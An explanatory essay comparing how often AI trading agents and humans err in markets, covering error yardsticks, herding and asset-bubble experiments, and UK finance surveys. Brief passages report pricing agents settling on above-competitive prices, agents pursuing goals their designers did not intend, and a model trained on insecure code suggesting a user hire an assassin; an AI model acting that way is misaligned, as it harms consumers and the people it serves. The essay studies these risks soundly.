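# Do AI agents err more or less than humans in markets, and how should the two be compared?

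## What the claim says and what it assumes

AI agents are programs that make and carry out decisions for a person or firm with little step-by-step direction. Economists call that person or firm the agent's principal, the same term they use for anyone represented by a human broker or buyer. In markets, AI agents trade shares, set prices, bargain and shop. People make many mistakes at this work, such as overpaying, chasing rising prices and stopping their search too early. Economists and computer scientists now study whether AI agents make fewer of these mistakes and, if so, whether markets work better.

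The claim that agents err no more than humans doing the same job is easy to confuse with the claim that they behave at least as badly. A remark such as "they are about as flawed as we are" could mean either, so one listener will conclude that delegating to agents is safe and another that there is nothing to gain from it.

If *a* is the agents' average error in some task and *h* is the humans', the ceiling is the claim that *a* ≤ *h*, and the floor is the claim that *a* ≥ *h*. Both are true only if *a* = *h*. A test that fails to find a difference supports neither claim, since a small test can miss a large gap. The two camps often measure different things. Optimists tend to count errors, meaning choices that serve the principal worse than another available choice would have, by a yardstick that someone has to pick. Pessimists often use "badly" to include conduct that serves the principal very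 well but harms everyone else, such as rival sellers' software keeping prices up. A person can therefore accept the ceiling for errors and the floor for conduct without contradiction.

### Three types of agent

The oldest type of agent follows fixed rules that a programmer writes in advance, such as "buy if the price falls below £20", so anyone who reads the rules can tell what the program will do.

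With reinforcement learning, the programmer specifies a reward, such as profit, rather than a strategy. The program tries actions and shifts towards those that have earned higher rewards. Its designers may be unable to explain afterwards why it sets the prices it does.

A language-model agent is built on a large language model, which developers train to predict the next word in an enormous body of text and then adjust with further training. The agent takes instructions in ordinary language, such as a request for a gas grill under £300, and uses other software to search, negotiate and pay. The types overlap, since developers also use reinforcement learning to adjust language models.

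*An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey chapter by the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025), likens writing a reward to writing a contract, neither of which can cover every circumstance. An agent may therefore be very good at pursuing a goal while its designer remains unsure which goal that is. Computer scientists call this the alignment problem, and it is much less acute for an agent that follows a one-line rule. Arguments about one type of agent often fail for another, so it helps to check which type each argument is about.

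### A market in miniature

Suppose three people each want one second-hand bicycle. A bicycle is worth £100 to Ann, £80 to Ben and £50 to Cal. Three sellers each have one identical bicycle, and the lowest prices they would accept are £30, £60 and £90.

The surplus from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, however the price divides it. If Ann buys from the £30 seller, the surplus is £70, whether she pays £35 or £95. The most this market can produce is £90: Ann and Ben buy, the two cheaper sellers sell, and Cal and the £90 seller go home. At a price of £70 this is what everyone would choose, because two people want to buy and two want to sell. A price and quantity at which the amounts wanted and offered are equal is a competitive equilibrium. (Any price between £60 and £80 would do here.)

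Nobody has to know that price beforehand. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. Many stock exchanges and laboratory experiments work this way.

Now suppose the traders use agents. If Ann's agent pays £75 where £70 would have been enough, Ann loses £5 and the seller gains it, so total surplus is still £90. But if Cal's agent overestimates what a bicycle is worth to him and pays £70 to the £60 seller, Cal loses £20. Ben, who would have gained £10 from that bicycle, buys nothing because only the £90 seller is left. Total surplus drops to £60, so allocative efficiency, the surplus realised as a share of the largest possible, is 67%. The mistake by Cal's agent reduces total surplus, unlike the one by Ann's, and a third of the £30 loss falls on Ben.

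### The optimistic argument

Spelled out, the case for letting agents take over market decisions has four premises:

1. An agent's decisions contain no more errors than those of the person it replaces.
2. Fewer individual errors give market outcomes at least as good.
3. Agents' errors are no more correlated than people's.
4. The experiments compare like with like.

The first two claims extend the argument from the individual to the market. The claim about correlation is needed because errors that occur together do not cancel out, and the claim about experiments is needed because without it there is little reason to believe the rest.

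In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues come closer to this position than other economists. They expect agents to "dramatically" reduce transaction costs, which are the costs of learning prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that the other side complies. An agent can request many quotes at once and read every review, which would not be worth a human's time. They also cite a study in which job seekers did better when interviewed by an AI system than by a human.

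Even rapid adoption of agents is not evidence that they err less than humans, because people may use them to save effort. Shahidi and colleagues write that people will use agents where they would otherwise decide poorly, but also where the agent's decision is of similar or even lower quality and saves a lot of effort. A shopper may be delighted to save three hours by letting an agent overpay by £5, even though she would have made a better purchase herself.

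How likely AI agents are to err depends on how much they have to know about the principal. Shahidi and colleagues contrast selling a house, where the owner mostly cares about price and speed, with buying one, where a dozen things matter (schools, commute, noise, the layout of the kitchen) and few buyers could state how they weigh them. The principal may fail to say what she wants, or the agent may misread what she says, and even small misreadings can add up. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Annie Liang in which software stand-ins search an unlimited pool of other people's stand-ins for a match. Once enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person. The model shows that unlimited search need not make up for a slightly wrong idea of what to look for, though this is a theoretical result about imperfect copies of people, not a measured error rate.

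The step from fewer errors to better markets is probably the weakest of the four, though it looks almost trivial. In bargaining, a principal often gains by sending someone who is less desperate for a deal than she is, and software makes this easy to arrange. Suppose Ann tells her agent never to pay above £50, and the seller, who would accept as little as £30, tells his never to accept less than £80. Each instruction could be shrewd against a softer opponent, but together they prevent the sale and destroy £70 of surplus. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of a "race to the bottom", in which everyone picks tougher agents and fewer deals go through. Errors can also make consumers better off. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh in which agents' purchases depart from what consumers prefer, which pushes market prices down and leaves consumers better off even after accounting for the harm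 from the mistakes. Shahidi and colleagues, though optimistic about costs, say that adopting agents may be rational for every consumer and firm and still lead to a poor result overall.

As for correlation, Hadfield and Koh give the conditions under which mistakes by shopping agents leave prices undistorted. Markets must be large, so that each consumer hardly affects the price, and the mistakes must be independent of each other and average out to zero. A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on independence. Let each of *N* traders misjudge an asset's value by an amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and let any two traders' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

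σ² × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) / *N*.

As the market grows, the standard deviation of the average error shrinks towards zero if ρ is zero, but settles near σ√ρ if ρ is positive. If agents' individual errors are typically half the size of people's but four times as correlated, the average error in a large market is as big as it would be with people. If they are more than four times as correlated, it is bigger. And if all agents share a bias, say towards one online marketplace, that bias remains in the average error however large the market is.

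People's errors are hardly independent either, because people read the same news and copy one another. The premise compares two groups, so settling it would require measuring both. Regulators are uneasy about it all the same, and have warned about what could happen. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison, as Constantin reported in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

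An experiment comparing agents with people is informative only if both face the same task with the same information and comparable stakes, and if the people are a sensible baseline (students, professional traders and ordinary shoppers are not interchangeable). Some tests have no human baseline. The September 2025 version of the chapter by Hadfield and Koh cites one in which GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of 2024 on that test, scored only 33% better than guessing on economic reasoning. Models have changed a great deal since, and even then there was no way to know from this result whether people would have done better.

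### The pessimistic argument

The argument that AI agents err at least as much as humans starts with their training text, which includes economics textbooks but also many accounts of how people behave. Hadfield and Koh note that where models depart from the rational chooser of the textbooks, they may show biases similar to ours. Models also have faults of their own. They may state things that have no basis, a third party may manipulate their choices, or they may have learned something nobody intended. For example, researchers who trained a model to write insecure code found that it would also suggest that a user with marital troubles hire an assassin. On this argument, human biases plus these extra faults must produce at least as much error as human biases alone.

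The addition is too quick because it assumes that models take over human biases at full strength and that nothing reduces the total. The same textbooks describe the biases and how to avoid them, and developers keep training a model after it has learned from text. Software also does not get tired when it compares insurance policies for hours. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which language models chose consistently with expected utility maximisation, the textbook standard for decisions under risk, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. They also cite researchers who question whether such models have stable preferences at all. Overall, AI agents could err more or less than humans, and the result could differ from one task to the next.

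The argument also applies only to agents that learned from human text. It doesn't cover fixed rules or pricing programs that learned from profits alone, since neither can have picked up human biases that way. There is a separate reason to expect such pricing programs to behave badly. In repeated pricing experiments, independent reinforcement-learning agents have ended up charging more than competitive prices, and this finding doesn't depend on their imitating people.

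Hadfield and Koh reject the conclusion, which they call "tempting", that agents are functionally similar to humans and that economists could therefore keep their models and change the labels. They are therefore not pessimists in this sense. They argue that there is too little evidence about how agents behave, and that what holds for present models may not hold for later ones. They add that small differences between agents and humans can grow when many of them interact, and that opaque systems may be pursuing a goal other than the one their designers meant. These objections apply to anyone who argues that agents are no worse than humans, or no better, because they resemble us, since both arguments rely on the similarity that Hadfield and Koh dispute.

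### How far agents act alone today

The most useful recent figures for finance come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the detailed questions on agents, and DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out their answers. About 80% had deployed agents, and another 14% planned to within a year. Most of these deployments support human decisions rather than fully replace them. Agents supported decisions at 80% of firms, carried out actions within preset rules at 46%, and needed human approval for certain actions at 22%. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with limited human involvement as they acted. No more than 9%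 used agents, or planned to within the year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

The figures are self-reported and, as Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out, describe only the firms that took part, but other evidence is consistent with them. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that drew on a *Financial Times* report about the survey. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and their local affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！證監調查*, 30% used agents and 25% were running pilots, mainly for tasks such as retrieving data, drafting and writing software, with some trading-related work.

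The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, as CIO Dive noted. The gap between this and the Bank's 2% most likely reflects different definitions of autonomy. A loose definition includes agents that act within preset rules, which 46% of the British firms had. The 2% that the Bank and the FCA reported in 2024 is not directly comparable with the 2026 figure either. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* shows that the 2024 figure was the share of AI uses with fully autonomous decision-making, whereas the 2026 figure is a share of firms.

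Errors may also be correlated across firms, because rivals that rent the same model share a source of mistakes. In the survey, the three largest suppliers of access to AI models accounted for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). It is unclear how much sharing a model makes firms' decisions coincide, since they give it their own data and instructions, and most still have a person between the model and the market.

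That person also makes the evidence harder to interpret. When a trader reviews an agent's proposals, the firm's results reflect their combined errors, so nobody can work out the agent's own error rate from those results. Automation is further along in pricing. Sellers on digital platforms already let algorithms set prices, and Hadfield and Koh cite a study of German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing arrived in 2017. Most of what we know about language-model agents that trade on their own comes from experiments.

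## What counts as an error in a market

To count an agent's errors, researchers need to know what its principal wants, and in an experiment there is often no principal to ask. They use one of four yardsticks:

1. Consistency: could all of the agent's choices come from a single set of preferences?
2. Profit: did the agent pick the option with the highest expected profit, given what it knew at the time?
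3. The principal's wishes: did the agent do what the principal wanted, including things other than money?
4. Resemblance to humans: did the agent choose as people do in the same task?

Suppose Ann wants a bicycle that a nearby shop sells for £75 and an online seller sells for £60. She would pay the extra £15 to keep the shop open, but an agent that always takes the lowest price will buy online. The purchase is an error judged by Ann's wishes, but not judged by whether the agent's choices are consistent, save the most money or, if most people in her town also buy online, resemble what humans do.

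A decision that is good by the profit yardstick can still lose money. Someone who pays £50 for a 70% chance of £100 gains £20 on average, but three times in ten she loses her £50. An experimenter who judged her by the outcome would sometimes count a good bet as an error.

Resemblance to humans is an odd standard for a trading agent, because a perfect copy of a human would also make the human's mistakes. The standard makes more sense for researchers who want to test a survey or an experiment on a language model before paying people to take part.

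An error also differs from a bias, which is a tendency to err in one direction. An agent that overestimates a bicycle's value by £20 half the time and underestimates it by £20 the other half has no bias but makes many errors. An agent that overestimates every bicycle's value by £5 is biased, but it wrongly buys a bicycle only when the price is above the bicycle's value by less than £5.

Misconduct means breaking a law or a duty to someone else, and it may be what makes the principal the most money. A choice can also be lawful, correct for the principal and harmful to others. Hansen and Lee (2025) give the example of withdrawals from an insolvent bank in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a US Federal Reserve working paper. Each depositor is right to withdraw, and the withdrawals may help discipline banks if people can tell insolvent banks from solvent ones. If they can't,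 a run may spread to solvent banks.

### Testing for consistency

Economists can check whether choices are consistent without knowing what anyone wants. Using a method called revealed preference, they infer what people prefer from what those people buy when they could have afforded something else.

Suppose Ben has £12 a day to spend on drinks for his office. On Monday tea costs £1 a cup and coffee £2, and he buys two teas and five coffees. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and he buys five teas and two coffees. Tuesday's order would have cost only £9 on Monday, so on Monday he seemed to prefer the order he bought. But Monday's order would have cost only £9 on Tuesday, so on Tuesday he seemed to prefer the opposite. If Ben prefers more drinks to fewer, no fixed set of preferences can produce both orders.

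Several indexes measure how bad such contradictions are. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) is the fraction of the budgets left after shrinking them just enough to remove the contradictions. Ben's score is 0.75, since £9 is 75% of £12, and a fully consistent buyer scores 1. The money pump index measures what a trader could earn from the contradiction. A trader who bought each order on the day it cost £9 and sold it to Ben for £12 on the other day would make £6 on sales of £24, or 25%.

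In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues applied this kind of test to GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT. The model divided budgets in decisions about risk, time (sooner or later), social preferences and food. The researchers scored its choices with four indexes, including the two above, and compared the scores with those from earlier studies of people. Hansen and Lee summarise the paper as concluding that the models tend to be more rational than humans.

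The models of 2023 are long out of date, and later findings are more mixed. The 2026 revision of Hansen and Lee's paper cites Bini and colleagues (2025), who ran a wide set of experiments on preferences and beliefs and found that advanced models often answered rationally. It also cites experiments in which models showed risk aversion and loss aversion (disliking a loss more than one likes an equal gain), and others in which models often departed from the rational choice in strategic games.

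A person can forgo profit and still get a high consistency score. Someone who prefers £40 for certain to a coin toss for £100 gives up £10 on average, but she is perfectly consistent if she always chooses that way. Judged by profit, she errs, even though she is choosing what she wants. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) surveys the field, including more demanding tests of whether choices fit a particular model of behaviour under risk, under uncertainty or over time.

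Basic consistency is an easy standard to meet. An agent that spent Ben's whole budget on tea every day would score a perfect 1, even if nobody in his office drank tea.

### When it pays to follow the crowd

Profit is a stricter standard, but the profit-maximising choice can be hard to identify. For example, suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 100 or 0. Each trader receives a private signal, good or bad, that is right 70% of the time. One trader has a bad signal but knows that the two traders before her had good ones.

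Each good signal multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 7/3 (0.7/0.3), and each bad signal multiplies them by 3/7. Her bad signal cancels one of the good ones, which leaves odds of 7 to 3, so the asset is worth 70 on average.

If the price is fixed at 50, she should buy, for an expected gain of 20. She is then following other people's trades against her own information, which economists call herding, and here it is correct. A fourth trader who understands this learns nothing from her purchase, since she would have bought with either signal. He is in the same position as she was, so he buys too, and so does everyone after him. In this situation, called an information cascade, people act the same way whatever their own signals are, so their trades no longer reveal those signals. If the asset is worthless, there is a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) that the first two signals are both wrong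 and everybody buys it.

If the price instead moves with each purchase, it should be about 84.5 after two purchases, because two good signals give odds of 49 to 9. Our trader still values the asset at 70, so she should sell, for an expected gain of 14.5. The price already reflects what the others knew, so only her own signal is new information.

A trader can follow a consistent rule and still err at one of the two prices. Someone who looks only at her own signal thinks the asset is worth 30, so she sells at either price. That is right at 84.5 but wrong at 50, where she loses 20 on average. Someone who copies the majority buys at either price, which is right only at 50.

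The calculation also assumes that the first two traders acted on their signals. If they bought on a whim, she can learn nothing from their purchases, so the asset is worth 30 and she should sell even at 50. Whether her decision is an error therefore depends on how the earlier traders made theirs.

So we can't measure errors just by counting how often people follow the crowd. In an experiment with people, Park and Sgroi (2016), in *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, found that much of the herding came from traders who should herd according to theory, and much of the contrarian trading came from traders who should go against the crowd.

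### Finance professionals and language models in the same experiment

Cipriani and Guarino (2009), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, tested this situation in an experiment with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. They traded in groups of eight, one at a time in random order, and everyone saw the trades and the price. Before each trade, all the participants stated what they would do with a good signal and with a bad one. This reveals herding directly, since a person who would buy with either signal is ignoring the signal.

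Cipriani and Guarino used two markets. In the fast-price market, the price adjusted fully to each trade, as in the 84.5 example, so participants were always right to follow their own signals. In the slow-price market, the computer that set the price used only a 15% probability that anything had happened to the asset, so it treated most trades as random. Participants with a signal knew that something had happened. After a run of purchases, the price could lag so far behind the information in those trades that buying was right even with a bad signal.

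The professionals rarely herded in the fast-price market, although some traded against the crowd. They herded more in the slow-price market, but Cipriani and Guarino found that the increase was smaller than theory suggests.

Hansen and Lee gave the same task to language-model agents, with instructions that mirrored the original ones. The four models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon. Each agent saw the earlier trades along with its own past decisions and reasons. The human figures come from the original experiment, and the agents' figures are averages over the four models.

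| Share of decisions (%) | Professionals, fast price | Agents, fast price | Professionals, slow price | Agents, slow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, good or bad | 45.7 | 61.0 | 50.9 | 97.4 |
| Follow one signal, do not trade on the other | 19.6 | 29.5 | 20.1 | 2.6 |
| Buy, or sell, whatever the signal | 19.0 | 9.4 | 12.0 | 0 |
| Do not trade, whatever the signal | 12.3 | 0.1 | 16.5 | 0 |
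| Do the opposite of the signal | 3.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Hansen and Lee call a decision "rational" if it follows the private signal. By this measure the agents were rational 61–97% of the time and the professionals 46–51%. Cascades made up 0–9% of the agents' decisions. Hansen and Lee put the human figure at around 20%, which is close to the 19% in the fast-price market. In the slow-price market the human figure was 12%, or 28.5% if one includes people who would not trade on either signal. The headline results are the same in the 2026 revision and in the slides Hansen and Lee presented that June.

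Results varied widely between models. In the fast-price market, Llama 3 followed its signal in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, but Claude 3.5 did so in only 37% and Nova Pro in 38%, both below the professionals. The agents' lead in that market also shrank when Hansen and Lee ran ten sessions instead of four. The share of decisions that followed the signal fell to 45% and the share that ignored it rose to 20%, both close to the professionals' figures. The agents still made none of the outright errors in the last row, and they remained ahead if one gives credit for following one signal and sitting out the other.

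The agents' explanations suggest why they deviated. In about 63% of them, the agent valued the asset from its own signal alone, which gives 70 for a good signal and 30 for a bad one. In one session, all the Claude 3.5 agents, given a bad signal at a price of 30, declined to trade because the price seemed fair. But the price already reflected earlier sales, so with one more bad signal the asset was worth about 15.5, and they should have sold. At a price of 15.5, other agents bought even with a bad signal, because they valued the asset at 30. All of the agents' cascades in the fast-price market were contrarian in this way.

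This evidence is limited because Claude 3.7 classified the explanations, including its own, and a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its decision. Still, the stated reasons fit the trades well. The agents avoided herding largely because they took little notice of the crowd, a habit that works well in the fast-price market but loses money elsewhere.

### The verdict when profit is the yardstick

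Hansen and Lee describe a decision in the slow-price market that counts as rational in the table but would lose money on average. After four purchases, one sale and one turn without a trade, the price had risen only from 50 to 61.77. Claude 3.7 decided to sell if its signal was bad, reasoning that the asset would then be worth 30 and the sale would earn 31.77. Given the earlier trades, the asset was worth about 83 even with a bad signal, so the sale would lose about 21 on average.

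Herding was the profit-maximising choice in 37% of the agents' decisions in the slow-price market, but the agents never herded. The professionals did little better. Hansen and Lee estimated by simulation in 2026 that herding was the profit-maximising choice in 39.5% of the professionals' decisions, and that they herded correctly in only 4%. An estimate was needed because Cipriani and Guarino did not publish this breakdown.

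The agents probably still do better by this measure, but perhaps not by much. Based on these figures, 61–63% of the agents' decisions maximised profit, compared with at most 55% of the professionals'. The 46-point gap in the table could therefore shrink to about six points.

The inputs are rough, though. In Hansen and Lee's simulation, the professionals trade against the crowd in 2.4% of slow-price decisions, whereas Cipriani and Guarino reported no contrarian trading there. The agents' figures also look odd. Three of the models followed their signals every time, and Hansen and Lee gave all the models the same random draws, so those three should have had identical opportunities to herd, yet the reported shares run from 22% to 47%.

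Hansen and Lee also tried a market with the price fixed at 50, which Cipriani and Guarino had earlier tested on students. The agents followed their own signals more than 99% of the time, although herding was the right choice in 38% of decisions. They therefore regularly made the mistake of selling an asset worth 70 or more for 50.

### What guidance changes

A bank that used such agents would presumably try to train them to correct this. As a substitute for that training, Hansen and Lee added a note to the prompt whenever theory favoured herding, stating that it was optimal to buy, or to sell, regardless of the signal. This gives the agent the answer, which no real market would do.

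With the notes, the agents herded in 47% of slow-price decisions. Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 herded in 75% of theirs, while Nova Pro never did and usually made no trade on one of the two signals. Average expected profit per decision rose from 3.80 to 14.95 lire, the experiment's play money. By Hansen and Lee's original measure, the agents got much worse, because the share of "rational" decisions fell from 97% to 19%.

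Not all of the extra profit is due to better decisions, because the agents' own trades shaped the market. Once they began to herd, the share of decisions in which herding was right rose from 37% to 82%. The 82% may be too high, since the figure for three of the models is 87.5%, or seven turns in eight, as if herding were right from the second turn onwards. Under Hansen and Lee's formulas, herding is not yet right on the second turn, because after a single purchase the price is 54, and a trader with a bad signal should value the asset at 49 and sell.

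Hansen and Lee point out in the revision that the guided agents also can't be compared with the professionals, who received no such notes. They don't report expected profits for the professionals either, so their results don't show which group would have earned more.

Decisions that were better for each principal sometimes made the market price much less accurate. In the revision, Hansen and Lee simulated 1,000 slow-price markets of 100 trades each, using the decision rates from the experiments. With ordinary agents, the price always ended within 5 of the asset's true value. With guided agents, it typically ended even closer, but in a few markets the first signals were misleading and everyone followed them. In those markets the price finished almost 100 away from the true value, even though the traders had mostly made the choice with the highest expected profit.

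### Instructions, colours and human likeness

The standard prompt explained how the agents would earn money but did not tell them to maximise it, so ignoring the crowd was arguably not an error. To test this, Hansen and Lee also told some agents to act as a robo-advisor, a program that manages investments, and to use "all available information to maximize payoff". In the slow-price market, herding was the right choice in 44% of these agents' decisions, and they herded correctly in 0.4%. Someone who had given that instruction could reasonably call the agents' failure to herd an error.

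The stakes also had little effect on the agents. They followed their signals in 97% of slow-price decisions when the prompt made the play money worthless, and in 95% when it made each lira worth a million pounds. Money usually improves people's performance in such experiments.

Changing the signal colours had a much larger effect. In the original experiment, a white signal was good and a blue one bad. Hansen and Lee first replaced white with green and blue with red, which changed little. They then made red good and green bad, and said so clearly in the instructions. In the slow-price market, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 99% to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents did the opposite of what their signal indicated.

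The average error rate of 25% describes none of the four models, because it came entirely from Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong. Llama 3 had a different problem and bought or sold regardless of its signal half the time. Claude 3.7, the newest model and the one that reasoned at length before answering, followed its signal every time.

The result with reversed colours is an error by almost any standard, because the models lose money and go against clear instructions. It is less certain whether people would make the same error. Hansen and Lee take the result as a sign that the models have absorbed human associations, and they expect that the colours would confuse people too, but they did not test any people.

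In other respects, it was hard to make the agents behave like humans. Hansen and Lee told some of them to act as a typical human being, "partly driven by greed and fear". In the fast-price market, these agents followed their signals in 90% of decisions, compared with 61% for agents without that instruction and 46% for the professionals. Other agents were given ages, jobs and degrees modelled on those of the London participants. These agents followed their signals 59% of the time, about as often as agents with no profile.

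## Bubbles and biases when agents trade assets

In the herding experiment, a computer set the price. When traders set the price themselves over repeated rounds, they can push it far above what the asset is worth, which economists call a bubble. People do this in the laboratory even when they have all the information they need to value the asset, so researchers have started running the same markets with AI agents.

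### A share worth exactly 14

The economists Smith, Suchanek and Williams published the classic design in 1988. Participants start with cash and shares and trade for a fixed number of periods. Each share pays a random dividend at the end of every period, and everyone knows the odds. Suppose the dividend is either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, so 0.7 on average, and a share is worthless after the last dividend. A share is then worth 3.5 on average with five dividends to come, 2.8 with four, and so on down to zero.

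The recent studies use a version in which the share's fundamental value, meaning what its future payments are worth today, stays constant. Cash earns 5% interest per period, and the experimenter buys back every share for 14 after the last dividend. In the final period, a share brings in 14.7 on average, from an average dividend of 0.7 and the buyback of 14. Cash of 14 also grows to 14.7 (14 × 1.05), so the share is worth 14 to anyone who doesn't mind the small risk. Since it is worth 14 in the last period, the same calculation gives 14 for the period before, and for every earlier one.

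In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this market for 30 periods with 342 people in 19 groups. The participants were students and staff at the California Institute of Technology and people recruited online. They could see the buyback price of 14 on their screens throughout, yet the average price was 31 and the highest was 102. Prices typically climbed and then crashed, although in a few markets they never came down.

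A trader can pay more than 14 for a share without making a mistake. If Ann pays 20, she gives up 1.00 in interest and receives 0.70 in dividends on average, so she comes out ahead if she can resell the share one period later for more than 20.30. In the last period she has nobody to resell it to, so the same purchase loses her 6.30 on average. We can therefore infer from a bubble that the market price is wrong, but not which traders made errors, because some may have correctly predicted that others would pay even more.

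### Language models as traders

Henning and colleagues then replaced the people with 20 copies of a single language model, and ran three such markets for each of six models. The prompt, which closely followed the human instructions, gave the dividends, the interest rate and the buyback price. It included a warning that shares bought for more than 14 near the end might fetch only 14, but did not state that a share was worth 14 throughout.

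Prices stayed much closer to 14 in the markets of all six models than in human markets. Grok-2 produced a modest bubble that burst, and GPT-3.5 produced one that didn't burst. Prices with Gemini 1.5 Pro were well below 14 at first, lower than any human market went. The agents' final portfolios were also more alike than people's, which suggests that their strategies varied less.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 models in a 20-period version of the same market. They analysed 3,211 price changes, or 169 sessions at 19 changes each. Their prompt gave the agents more help, describing each as a rational, profit-maximising trader and stating that the fundamental value was exactly 14 at all times. Some models still produced bubbles.

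The table shows the typical gap between the price and 14 when all the traders were copies of one model. (It is the square root of the mean squared gap, so large gaps count for more.)

| Traders | 30 periods, value not stated | 20 periods, value stated |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | – |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
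| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | – | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | – | 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | – | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | – | 0.03 |

Ouyang and Sui conclude that AI agents reproduce the behaviour of human investors. The price curves do have a similar shape on average, rising and then falling. But Ouyang and Sui ran no human markets, and even the worst model in their study had about half the error of the people in the other study. The human figure is probably too low, if anything, because it describes the average of 19 price paths, and averaging smooths out the extremes. The figure for GPT-3.5 looks too high, because Henning and colleagues also report that its prices averaged 16.5 with a standard deviation of 0.9, which implies a typical gap of about 2.6.

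The people also had time limits, with 20 seconds to enter orders and 30 seconds to make forecasts, and they had to choose between lotteries in every round. The agents had neither the time limits nor the lotteries. This may explain part of their lead, though a firm that wants fast decisions might consider it a fair advantage.

### Selling winners and chasing trends

Ouyang and Sui looked for two biases well known in human investors. One is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost value. Suppose two traders each own a share of the same stock, now priced at 18, and one paid 15 while the other paid 21. Those purchases are in the past, so the price each trader paid shouldn't affect whether they sell.

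An agent was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to be a net seller when its shares were worth more than it had paid for them. The difference shrank to between 1.6 and 3.3 points once Ouyang and Sui accounted for the agent's price forecasts.

This should not all be read as bias, because the calculation treats agents' starting shares as if they had bought them for 14. An agent that never buys another share therefore has a gain exactly when the price is above 14, which is also when shares are overpriced and selling makes sense. Separating bias from good judgement would require comparing agents who face the same price in the same round but paid different amounts.

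The other bias is extrapolation, which means expecting recent price changes to continue. After a 10% price rise in the latest period, agents' forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were 4 to 6 percentage points higher. They gave less weight to older price changes. The share is always worth 14, so a price rise is not evidence that its value has changed. But a rise may help predict the next price, so extrapolating is only an error if the forecasts turn out wrong.

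Henning and colleagues compared forecasts with later prices. GPT-3.5 agents' forecasts for ten periods ahead were 8.6 too high on average, compared with 2.1 for GPT-4o and 0.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People's forecasts were only about 0.5 too high on average, but their errors had a standard deviation of 25, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was therefore much more biased than people but usually closer to the actual price, although it was also forecasting a much less volatile market.

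Many agents seem to have known that they were overpaying. Ouyang and Sui had a DeepSeek model score the agents' notes from 0 to 1 for each of 20 kinds of reasoning. The score for buying an overpriced share to resell it was about 0.2 higher when the price was above 14. Ann reasons this way when she pays 20, and she can be right.

Ouyang and Sui found that extra instructions had a large effect on the market price, which was 17.0 without them. Telling all the agents to chase trends raised the price to 22.3, while telling them to rely less on trends lowered it to 15.4. Instructions that strengthened loss aversion lowered it to 14.1, almost exactly the right price. Loss aversion is usually considered a bias, so in this case more biased traders produced a more accurate price.

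### When forecasts alone set the price

In another type of experiment, participants don't trade at all. Six people forecast the price of a share, and a formula turns their forecasts into the price. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave this task to 15 language models and compared them with six human markets that Hommes and three co-authors published in 2008. The share pays an average dividend of 3 and interest is 5%, so its fundamental value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. Participants know both of these numbers, but nobody tells them the value or the formula:

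price now = (average forecast for the next period + 3) / 1.05.

The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, and 193 if the forecasts average 200. Participants earn up to 1,300 points per period for accuracy and nothing if they are off by more than 7. Someone who works out that the asset is worth 60 and always forecasts 60 therefore earns nothing during a bubble.

Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble strictly, as a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row. Five of the six human markets had one. Among the models, o3-mini, o3, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced a bubble in every run (6 to 20 runs per model), and Qwen3-32B did so in 40% of its runs. The other ten models never did. Prices stayed at or very near 60 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, while the remaining seven models made biased forecasts without driving the price very high.

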